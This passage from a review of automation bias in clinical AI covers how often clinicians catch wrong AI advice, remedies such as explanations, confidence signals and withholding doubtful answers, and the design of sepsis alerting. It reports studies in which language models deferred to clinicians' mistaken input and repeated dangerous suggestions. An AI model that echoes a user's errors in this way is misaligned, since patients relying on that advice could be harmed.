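| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 | 52% | 34% | 31 of 48 (65%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 | 28% | 22% | 22 of 34 (65%) | 473 of 797 (59%) |
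| Hedman and colleagues | 777 of 5,439 | 41% | 25% | 148 of 322 (46%) | 784 of 1,530 (51%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Not measured | 20% to 46%, by experience | Not measured | Not measured |
| Qazi trial | 3 of 6 cases | Not measured | 54% to 62%, estimated | Not measured | Not measured |

When the studies are compared on the same denominator, the one with the most reassuring headline result has one of the lowest shares of wrong AI outputs that still ended in a right answer. The dermatologists and the pathologists both kept 65% of their right answers, although one group was answering exam questions and the other was reading slides.

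The two middle columns correspond to the two baselines introduced at the start, AI acting alone and clinicians without AI. The AI alone would have been wrong in all of these cases, and clinicians corrected between a fifth and a third of them in the first three experiments. But the wrong outputs also made clinicians less accurate than those working without AI, by 18 percentage points in dermatology, 7 in pathology and 17 in the eardrum study.

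People sometimes change their answers on a second look for no particular reason, so the AI may not have caused all the losses of right answers. The cases in which the AI agreed with a right first answer give an idea of how often this happens. In those cases, participants in the eardrum study abandoned 9% of their right first answers, and the pathologists abandoned 0.5%. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 54% and 35%, so random changes explain only a small part of those losses.

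In both the pathology study and the CORA study, clinicians and software tended to be wrong on the same cases, as the critics had predicted. This contradicts the argument from redundancy, which assumes that their errors are unrelated. Pathologists working alone were wrong in 15% of the readings that PulmoFoundation got right and 72% of those it got wrong. Physicians working alone in the CORA study were wrong on 27% of the decisions that CORA got right and 48% of those it got wrong. Multiplying the clinicians' error rate by the software's would therefore greatly overestimate the protection patients received.

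In pathology, 81 of the 93 wrong diagnoses that pathologists shared with the AI were on cases they had also got wrong without it. Automation bias can therefore explain at most the other 12 failures to catch the AI's error. More scepticism about the AI would not have helped much with the 81, though a further stain or a second specialist might have.

### Draft replies and missing content

In all but one of the experiments in the table, the AI offered an answer that clinicians could look up or compare with their own. Software that writes replies to patients' messages instead gives the doctor a finished text. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) gave primary care doctors drafts of such replies that contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to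 Patient Portal Messages?*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors, which would imply a group of about 20.

This catch rate of one third is close to the rate for dermatologists, but the consequences of a missed error could be more direct because the patient reads the draft once the doctor sends it, and no radiologist, pharmacist or nurse has to act on it first. If the message tells a patient to keep taking a drug they should stop, only the patient is left to catch the mistake.

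Doctors may use drafts more sparingly in practice than in an experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in live record systems, where clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. The edits may only have shortened the text, since the AI's drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. A doctor can shorten a message without noticing that its advice is wrong.

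A draft can also be wrong by leaving something out. Suppose a patient writes that her calf has been sore since a long flight, and the AI drafts friendly advice about stretching. Every sentence may be true, but the doctor has to realize without prompting that she may have a blood clot and should come in today. A doctor who sends the draft unchanged makes an omission error.

The experiments provide much less evidence about omission errors than about commission errors. In most of them, the software displayed an answer for every case, and researchers counted how often people adopted a wrong one. When software fails to flag an abnormal head CT, the radiologist has no claim to dispute and may not slow down at all. Some of the wrong answers in the experiments resembled a missed flag, such as calling a cancer benign, but the pathologists still had a stated diagnosis to question.

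Measuring omission errors requires a comparison group that works without the tool. Suppose the tool fails to flag 100 bleeds among ordinary scans. Radiologists working without the tool find 90 of them, and radiologists using it find 75. The tool would then account for 15 of the second group's 25 misses. Without the first group, an investigator might attribute all 25 to the tool, or none.

### Trust and acceptance

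Clinicians can doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) showed this with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant saw 21 invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted by a language model. Eleven of the 21 cases had deliberately wrong AI output. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

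The clinicians rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

The true rejection rate may be even lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. If all 50 were for wrong recommendations, participants deliberately rejected only 324 of the 748, or 43%. But the participants came from a paid online panel, their professional status was self-reported, and most were nurses, who may rarely have to settle a diagnosis alone. The experiment is better evidence of the gap between trust and acceptance than of how many errors a physician would catch.

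A hospital that relied on a staff survey could therefore conclude that nurses were catching a tool's bad advice when they were missing half of it.

Clinicians' confidence is no better as a warning sign. In the eardrum study, participants' accuracy on the three misleading photographs fell by 16 points, but their average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale.

### Why the results differ

How often clinicians catch wrong output depends on the task, even among the same clinicians using the same software. Eight pathologists using PulmoFoundation still reached the right diagnosis in 13 of 24 readings when it was wrong about whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung or spread there, but in 2 of 24 when it was wrong about the subtype of a lung cancer. Each figure comes from only three cases read by eight people, so a single misleading slide could account for much of the difference.

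Experience helped clinicians in nearly every study that examined it, though perhaps not by making them warier of the AI. On the misleading eardrum photographs, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% without the AI to 36% with it, and medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. Both groups lost about 20 points, so the experienced doctors did better mainly because they knew more about eardrums to begin with.

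There is also some evidence that clinicians are wary of AI output. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts moved their estimates less towards the AI's. That protects them against bad advice but also means they benefit less from good advice. This may partly explain why senior pathologists gained only 4.4 points from PulmoFoundation while junior ones gained 12.5, although the seniors also had less room to improve.

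The figures don't clearly support sceptics' prediction that clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Pathologists, who met wrong AI output in 2.3% of readings, were right on 22% of those readings, while doctors in the Qazi trial, who faced errors in half their cases, were right on more than half of the cases with errors. But the pathologists had also got most of their readings with wrong output wrong unaided. At keeping answers they had got right unaided, they did as well as the dermatologists, who met wrong output five times as often, and better than the participants in the eardrum study.

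None of these researchers varied the error rate while keeping the cases the same, as a fair test would require. A researcher could show two groups of radiologists the same ten wrong outputs, mixed with 90 correct ones for the first group and 990 for the second. If the second group caught fewer errors, their rarity would be the likely cause, though fatigue from reading ten times as many scans could also explain the difference.

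How plausible an error looks probably matters more than how often errors occur. The contrast between 92% and 35% in the CORA study suggests this, as do the weights Rosbach and colleagues estimated for the AI's advice. When the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's own, it accounted for about 0.74 of the final estimate. When it was further away, its weight fell to 0.30. The experts could often tell that the AI's figure was off, but they still moved part of the way towards it.

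This is a reason to be careful with results from planted errors. A researcher who invents a mistake chooses how obvious to make it, and that choice can produce almost any interception rate. The CORA and pathology studies used errors from real software, so the researchers didn't choose how obvious they were. Such errors also tend to fall on cases that are hard for people. Although the two studies included only 92 and 120 wrong outputs, they are the better guide to what reviewers would catch in practice, which was around a quarter to a third of those outputs.

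People who emphasise the organisation of work can fairly reply that almost nobody has tested their view here. The participants did not have to run a ward and could not phone a colleague. Rosbach and colleagues did vary the time available, and the errors grew with less time, but a ten-second countdown on a single image does little to reproduce the conditions of a night shift with thirty scans waiting.

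## Whether training and design reduce automation bias

Manufacturers and hospitals can try to raise the share of wrong AI outputs that clinicians catch. They can show clinicians how the software reached its answer or how sure it is, have clinicians answer before the software does, hold back doubtful answers, or train staff.

Making clinicians more suspicious of AI can do more harm than good. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians accept 60 of the wrong answers and 810 of the 900 right ones. After a stern warning about AI, they accept 40 of the wrong answers and 630 of the right ones. The warning prevents 20 errors, but clinicians also reject 180 more right answers. If they settle on a wrong answer of their own in a fifth of those 180 cases, the warning causes 36 new errors. A good remedy for automation bias helps clinicians tell right advice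 from wrong, so tests of a remedy should report how often clinicians accept each kind.

### Explanations

An AI tool's explanation is meant to expose bad reasoning. If a head CT tool reports a bleed but highlights a patch of bone, the radiologist should realise something has gone wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised vignette study in *JAMA*.

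Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. Participants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI and then six with its predictions. For 226 of them, each prediction came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the software most. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

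The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are not evidence of pneumonia.

Clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them, so heatmaps did not seem to discourage clinicians from following good advice. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss.

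A heatmap shows which part of an image the software used, but not what information it took from that area. If a collarbone is highlighted, the clinician has to work out that the software is estimating age from bone and using age as a shortcut to predict pneumonia, which few people would do in the middle of a shift. Heatmaps also added little in a later experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the areas it had used. The last increase was not statistically significant.

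Language models can explain their output in words, which ought to be easier to check. To compare explanation formats, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected.

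Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but their results for cases where the AI's advice was wrong only partly support this.

| GPT-4's output | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both right | Followed when both were wrong |
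|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to protect radiologists from wrong advice when compared with the list, but they followed wrong advice about as often when shown the reasoning as when shown only the diagnosis. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they still followed it 94.0% of the time, which suggests that many were not checking the steps closely.

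Part of the 12.2-point gain came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after statistical adjustment for accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

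The 80% figure for lists is concerning because doctors use them all the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of a sixth. The figure also depends on which cases GPT-4 got wrong in that format, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Citations in the CORA study had a similar effect when they seemed to support a wrong answer.

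The wider literature is just as mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with showing the software's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, and 22, including some of the same studies, found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

### Confidence signals

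Clinicians can use a confidence signal to decide which AI outputs to check most carefully. Radiologists who cannot scrutinise every output might manage to scrutinise one in ten, if the signal identifies the ones that most need checking.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial from the team that ran the earlier Qazi trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a traffic light for the advice on each case.

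The light's colour was based on how confident three language models rated themselves in the advice. According to the trial's registry entry, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave a rating of 100%.

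Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the most direct evidence that a design change can help, because the trial was randomised and included wrong advice. But the trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for most of the improvement.

The score also averages over cases with right and wrong advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice. They could equally have gained 20 points on those cases and lost 5 on the others by rejecting good advice. Both patterns give an average gain of about 7.6 points, and a hospital deciding whether to use the cues would want to know which one occurred.

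An inaccurate signal could leave clinicians worse off than no signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that clinicians with no traffic light catch 40 of every 100 wrong answers. With the light, they catch 70% of the wrong answers marked red but only 10% of the rest, because the absence of red reassures them. If the light marks 80 of the 100 wrong answers red, they catch 58. If it marks only 40, they catch 34, fewer than with no light. With these figures, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the wrong answers red.

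False red lights can also lead clinicians to reject correct advice. If the same tool gives 900 correct answers and the light turns red for a tenth of them, it flags 90 correct answers, compared with the 80 wrong answers that the better light flags. A clinician who rejected every flagged answer would then reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

The trial may overstate how well its traffic light works. The researchers planted the errors, so none of the three rating models had made them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make the same ones. A mistake that all three missed would get a green light.

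Developers can instead base the signal on a tool's past record. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this with software that looks for a torn ligament in knee scans. They sorted its outputs into nine ranges and used 2,273 earlier scans to measure how often it was right in each range. Forty clinicians then read 200 new scans with and without the AI, two weeks apart. When they used the AI, they saw a colour and the accuracy figure for the relevant range beside each of its diagnoses.

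These clinicians were better at telling good advice from bad than those in the dermatology, pathology and eardrum experiments. They kept about 76% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected about 97% of their errors when it was right. The display may have little to do with the difference, because no group saw the AI without it. A torn ligament may also be easier to judge. In addition, a record of past accuracy can go out of date.

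### Who answers first

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should make a wrong suggestion easier to resist, but it may also make clinicians cling to their first answer when the AI is right.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of work in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and then revised them after seeing its analysis.

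Physicians who answered before seeing the AI scored 75% overall, which rose to 82% after they saw it. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, but the 3-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. Seeing the AI first had a clearer advantage, 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), on the decisions that would most affect a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

This result does not show that seeing the AI first is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. When advice is that good, almost any arrangement that makes physicians defer to it will raise their scores. To test fairly whether an arrangement protects against errors, a study would need to include a substantial number of wrong AI answers.

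The trial gives some idea of how often a second opinion from AI makes physicians' answers worse. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Those physicians may have gained less because they kept to their own answers, but the AI's advice had also changed. Everett and colleagues instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of cases from the group that answered first, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when the AI had not seen the physician's answers.

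Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in simulations with 21 versions of eight language models. They gave each model 61 published hospital cases, either alone or with a clinician's notes. Some notes had an expert's list of diagnoses, including the right one. Others left out the right diagnosis and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose, some of them dangerous.

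Expert notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis, though some of that gain came from copying. On average, misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, but GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while versions of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The models also repeated harmful suggestions, which clinicians had graded by how badly they could injure a patient. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs.

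A doctor who suspects a harmless migraine and asks the AI to comment may therefore get the same idea back and take it as confirmation. About 96% of the physicians in the Everett trial said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. The AI is then no longer the independent second check that the redundancy argument relies on, this time because the doctor's view influenced its output.

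Choosing a model that defers less to clinicians helps only partly. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians disputed the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o deferred almost every time, whether the clinician was right or wrong. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length before answering abandoned a correct diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of cases, but they accepted a correction in just 27% or so of the cases they had got wrong.

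Stating uncertainty worked better. With an added sentence saying that the clinician was not confident, all three models tested recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. However, the sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. A doctor who is confidently wrong is also unlikely to type such a sentence, so the software would have to add it.

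A hospital could keep the doctor and the AI from influencing each other's answers by sending the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded one. This would take extra time, and neither group in the Everett trial worked this way. For models that readily agree with their users, Lopez and colleagues recommend the first step, asking the model before telling it what the doctor thinks.

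### Withholding doubtful answers

Software can also withhold an answer that is more likely to mislead than to help, so that clinicians can't defer to it.

Wang and colleagues worked out such a rule from their knee-scan experiment. Across 8,000 readings with AI, its advice led clinicians to correct 833 mistakes and to change 132 right answers to wrong ones. These 132 changes made up 45.5% of clinicians' errors with the AI. The researchers estimated how the AI's chances of correcting or misleading a clinician varied with its output, and found a middle range in which it was more likely to mislead than to correct. In part of that range, clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it.

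The proposed rule hides the AI's diagnosis in that range and shows it everywhere else. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of misled answers by 41.7%. Clinicians would also lose some correct advice, but the rule is designed to withhold advice only where showing it is expected to do more harm than good.

No clinician used the rule. The researchers simulated it by replacing each reading in the hidden range with the one the same clinician had made without AI. They also derived the rule from the same readings they tested it on, which tends to make a rule look better than it will be on new patients. A clinician who sees a blank may also behave differently from one who never had the AI. The blank could prompt a careful second look, or leave someone who has come to depend on the software less sure what to do.

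Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, extended the idea by training a separate model to predict when the main one is likely to be wrong, including for particular groups of patients. They too simulated the clinicians, using hospital records to model decisions about which patients would die, need intensive care or return to hospital. When the AI was better than the clinicians, suppressing its doubtful predictions improved their joint accuracy without making errors more uneven between groups. When the clinicians were better, their judgement alone was often at least as fair.

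A hospital can put the same question to a language model many times and keep only the advice that recurs often. Lopez and colleagues kept only next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps, a kind of loss that researchers rarely measure when they test a remedy.

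Withholding doubtful results is harder with a triage tool that marks only suspicious scans. If the head CT tool withheld a result, the scan would look the same as one the tool had cleared, and the elderly man would still wait. The software would have to mark the scan as "not assessed" and give it a suitable place in the queue.

### Training

Training could teach clinicians where a tool tends to fail, or just remind them that it sometimes fails. Several trials have used trained clinicians but have not tested whether the training worked.

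*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial completed by 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Both groups had the training, so the trial measured the effect of the model, not the training. In the earlier American trial, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. The larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to training, because the doctors there started from a much lower score and had far more room to improve.

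The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could use it. Even after training, doctors left a good deal of correct advice unused.

Other results suggest that training has limits. In the first Qazi trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given wrong advice. Wang and colleagues showed clinicians examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and told them not to rely completely on the software, yet it still misled them 132 times. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. Even after training, people will find it hard to correct for an influence they do not notice.

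None of these studies compared trained and untrained clinicians who received the same wrong advice, and published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits before working through cases with a chatbot, but this was closer to a teaching exercise than to a test of whether such teaching works.

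A proper trial would randomly assign clinicians to training or no training, then give both groups a mixture of correct and incorrect advice. If the trained group rejected more incorrect advice without also rejecting more correct advice, the training would have improved their judgement. If they rejected more of both, it would have had the same effect as the stern warning. Until someone runs that trial, hospitals that list training as a safeguard in their hazard logs have little evidence of how many errors the training prevents.

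### Which remedies have evidence

| Remedy | Kind of test | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Randomised, written cases with X-rays | No significant protection | No sign of more rejection |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Randomised, published cases | No better than a bare diagnosis | No sign of more rejection |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Randomised, written cases | Better scores overall, not reported separately | Not reported separately |
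| Answering before the AI | Randomised, written cases | Not tested | Lower scores on diagnosis and next steps |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Simulation | An estimated 41.7% fewer misled answers | Some good advice lost |
| Training | No comparison with untrained clinicians | Unknown | Unknown |

The traffic light has the strongest case for a larger trial, and withholding should be tested for the first time with real clinicians. The evidence on heatmaps is strong enough to conclude that manufacturers should not rely on them to protect against a biased model.

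All these results come from written cases, stored scans or simulations. A more realistic simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, gave doctors spoken suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and also found signs of over-reliance. Strong and colleagues found that relatively few of their 140 studies linked working with AI to outcomes that matter to patients. The physicians in the traffic-light trial saw six lights in about 75 minutes. A doctor on a busy ward might see hundreds in a week, many of them false alarms, and could soon stop looking at them.

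## Alerts, escalation and local changes in live care

An AI output on a ward has to reach someone who is free to act on it, and early enough to help. Some hospitals and clinics have changed how staff organise their work around an AI tool, which gives a rough test of the view that how work is organised matters most.

### Sepsis alerts that staff ignore

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when someone's risk rises. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic, which sells electronic record systems. The first version of this model, mentioned earlier, scored only 0.63 in an outside test.

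That test, from 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis but sent alerts on 18% of all stays, or about eight stays with alerts for every sepsis case it found. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The test also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, which may explain part of the gap between its results and the company's.

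Many of the correct alerts came too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already worried about.

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same article. This figure doesn't separate correct alerts from false ones. Suppose 120 of 1,000 alerts are correct and staff respond to 130. Experienced nurses who can recognize plausible alerts might respond to 100 of the 120 correct ones, while staff choosing at random would respond to about 16. The health system can find out which is happening only by checking what happened to the patients whose alerts nobody answered.

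Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, with scores between 0.82 and 0.92. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

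Three local decisions affect what staff experience with this model. One is the alert threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more patients.

The usefulness of Epic's sepsis model also depends on how quickly staff take blood. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model gave no usable warning. At Emory, the share was 10%. A department could get more from the same software by testing blood sooner, which would give the model earlier information even if staff responded to its scores in the same way.

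The third decision is how often to repeat an alert. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold can trigger repeated alerts. If every repeat is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing further alerts on the same patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the number, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Silencing can also delay a warning that a patient is getting worse. If a nurse examines a patient after an 8 a.m. alert and finds nothing wrong, and the patient deteriorates at 11, the software sends no new alert until 4 p.m. unless the hospital makes an exception for a sharp rise in the score.

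### Nurses who phone doctors

Duke University Hospital's emergency department began using a model called Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watched the model's dashboard and phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse then tracked whether treatment happened on time.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins interviewed the people involved for their 2020 report, *Repairing Innovation*. The nurses had to call doctors about the doctors' own patients, often without having seen those patients themselves, because of a prediction that nobody could fully explain. They learned to read the chart before calling, wait until the doctor was less busy, and adjust their approach to each doctor. The software's designers had not planned most of this work, but the alerts would have been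 much less useful without it.

Duke's arrangement added a check between the software's output and the doctor's response. A nurse who reads the chart can discard some false alarms, and a doctor cannot dismiss a phone call as easily as a pop-up. But a nurse who wrongly decides not to call stops a correct warning from reaching the doctor. The work also takes nurses' time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that sorting alerts before they reach doctors can reduce doctors' workload by moving it to someone else.

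In 2025, researchers published a test of the Sepsis Watch model at several other sites. Wong and colleagues list Sepsis Watch among the models with higher reported accuracy than the second version of Epic's model. Such tests cover only the predictions, and a hospital that installs the model still has to find nurses to make the calls.

### Does a quick response save lives?

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to open a page in the patient's record and say whether they agree that the patient may have sepsis. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among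 patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the link between quick responses and better outcomes as the result of a trial, but nobody assigned response times at random. Clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when sepsis is obvious, and those patients may do better anyway.

Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and another 1,000 have a confusing illness. However quickly staff respond, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second die. Staff respond quickly to 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the confusing ones. Of the 1,200 patients who got a quick response, 160 die (13.3%). Of the other 800, 140 die (17.5%). A quick response appears to reduce mortality by about four points, even though it had no effect on survival in this example.

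Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, which should remove part of this bias, but hospital records may not capture everything that makes a case confusing. Staffing could also distort the comparison, because a short-staffed unit answers alerts late and delays other care too.

MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, avoided this problem by randomising patients. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported the results in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2022. When Epic's first model flagged a patient in the intervention group, an alert appeared in the record and went to the emergency department's pharmacist. The other group had standard care, and staff did not see the model's warnings about them. Among 598 patients, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent more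 days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

This is good evidence that a much-criticised model can help when its warnings reach a person who can speed up treatment. It cannot show how much the pharmacist contributed, because every alert went to both the record and the pharmacist. The first Epic model's performance also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists outside tests in which it scored from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

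The same pattern appears outside sepsis. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, found a clear difference between decision-support tools that hospitals had built into their workflows and tools that only displayed alerts. With one of the built-in tools, which guided pneumonia treatment, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower. Hospitals that redesign their workflows may also be better run in other ways, so the lower odds may not be due entirely to the software and the redesign.

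### The parts of an escalation protocol

These deployments differ mainly in what happens after the software produces a warning. An escalation protocol has to settle five things.

| Part | In the sepsis deployments | For the head CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk score above a threshold that each hospital sets | An unflagged scan of a patient on a blood thinner has waited 30 minutes |
| Recipient | A rapid response nurse at Duke; a pharmacist and the treating clinicians at MetroHealth | The duty radiologist, by phone |
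| Time limit | Three hours in the TREWS analysis, which the researchers chose for comparing patients | The radiologist opens the scan within 15 minutes |
| Authority to decide | The emergency doctor at Duke, after the nurse's call | Any emergency doctor may demand an urgent reading, and the radiologist may not refuse |
| Fallback | A second doctor takes the nurse's call if the first does not answer (a hypothetical rule) | The call goes to the consultant at home, then to a reading service elsewhere |

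Something other than an AI alert can trigger escalation. The tool missed the elderly man's bleed, so there was no alert to escalate. Only a rule based on waiting time, or on a clinician's disagreement with the tool, would have got his scan read.

The time limit for responding to an alert should start when the trigger occurs, not when the recipient first sees the message. Otherwise, an alert that sits unread for two hours and is answered five minutes after it is opened counts as a success. The right limit depends on the illness, and an interval researchers chose for an analysis is a poor substitute for a clinical deadline.

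A nurse at Duke could phone a doctor but had no authority to make the doctor treat the patient, which matters most when the two disagree. If a nurse thinks a doctor has wrongly dismissed a warning, the protocol should specify whom the nurse can call next and that nobody will hold the call against the nurse.

Hospitals can easily overlook the need for a backup contact because someone usually answers the first call. Suppose the duty radiologist answers 80% of calls within ten minutes. Adding an equally reliable second person raises the share answered to 96%, provided one person's availability doesn't depend on the other's. If a major accident keeps both busy, the second person doesn't help, so someone in another building may be a better backup.

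### When responses fade

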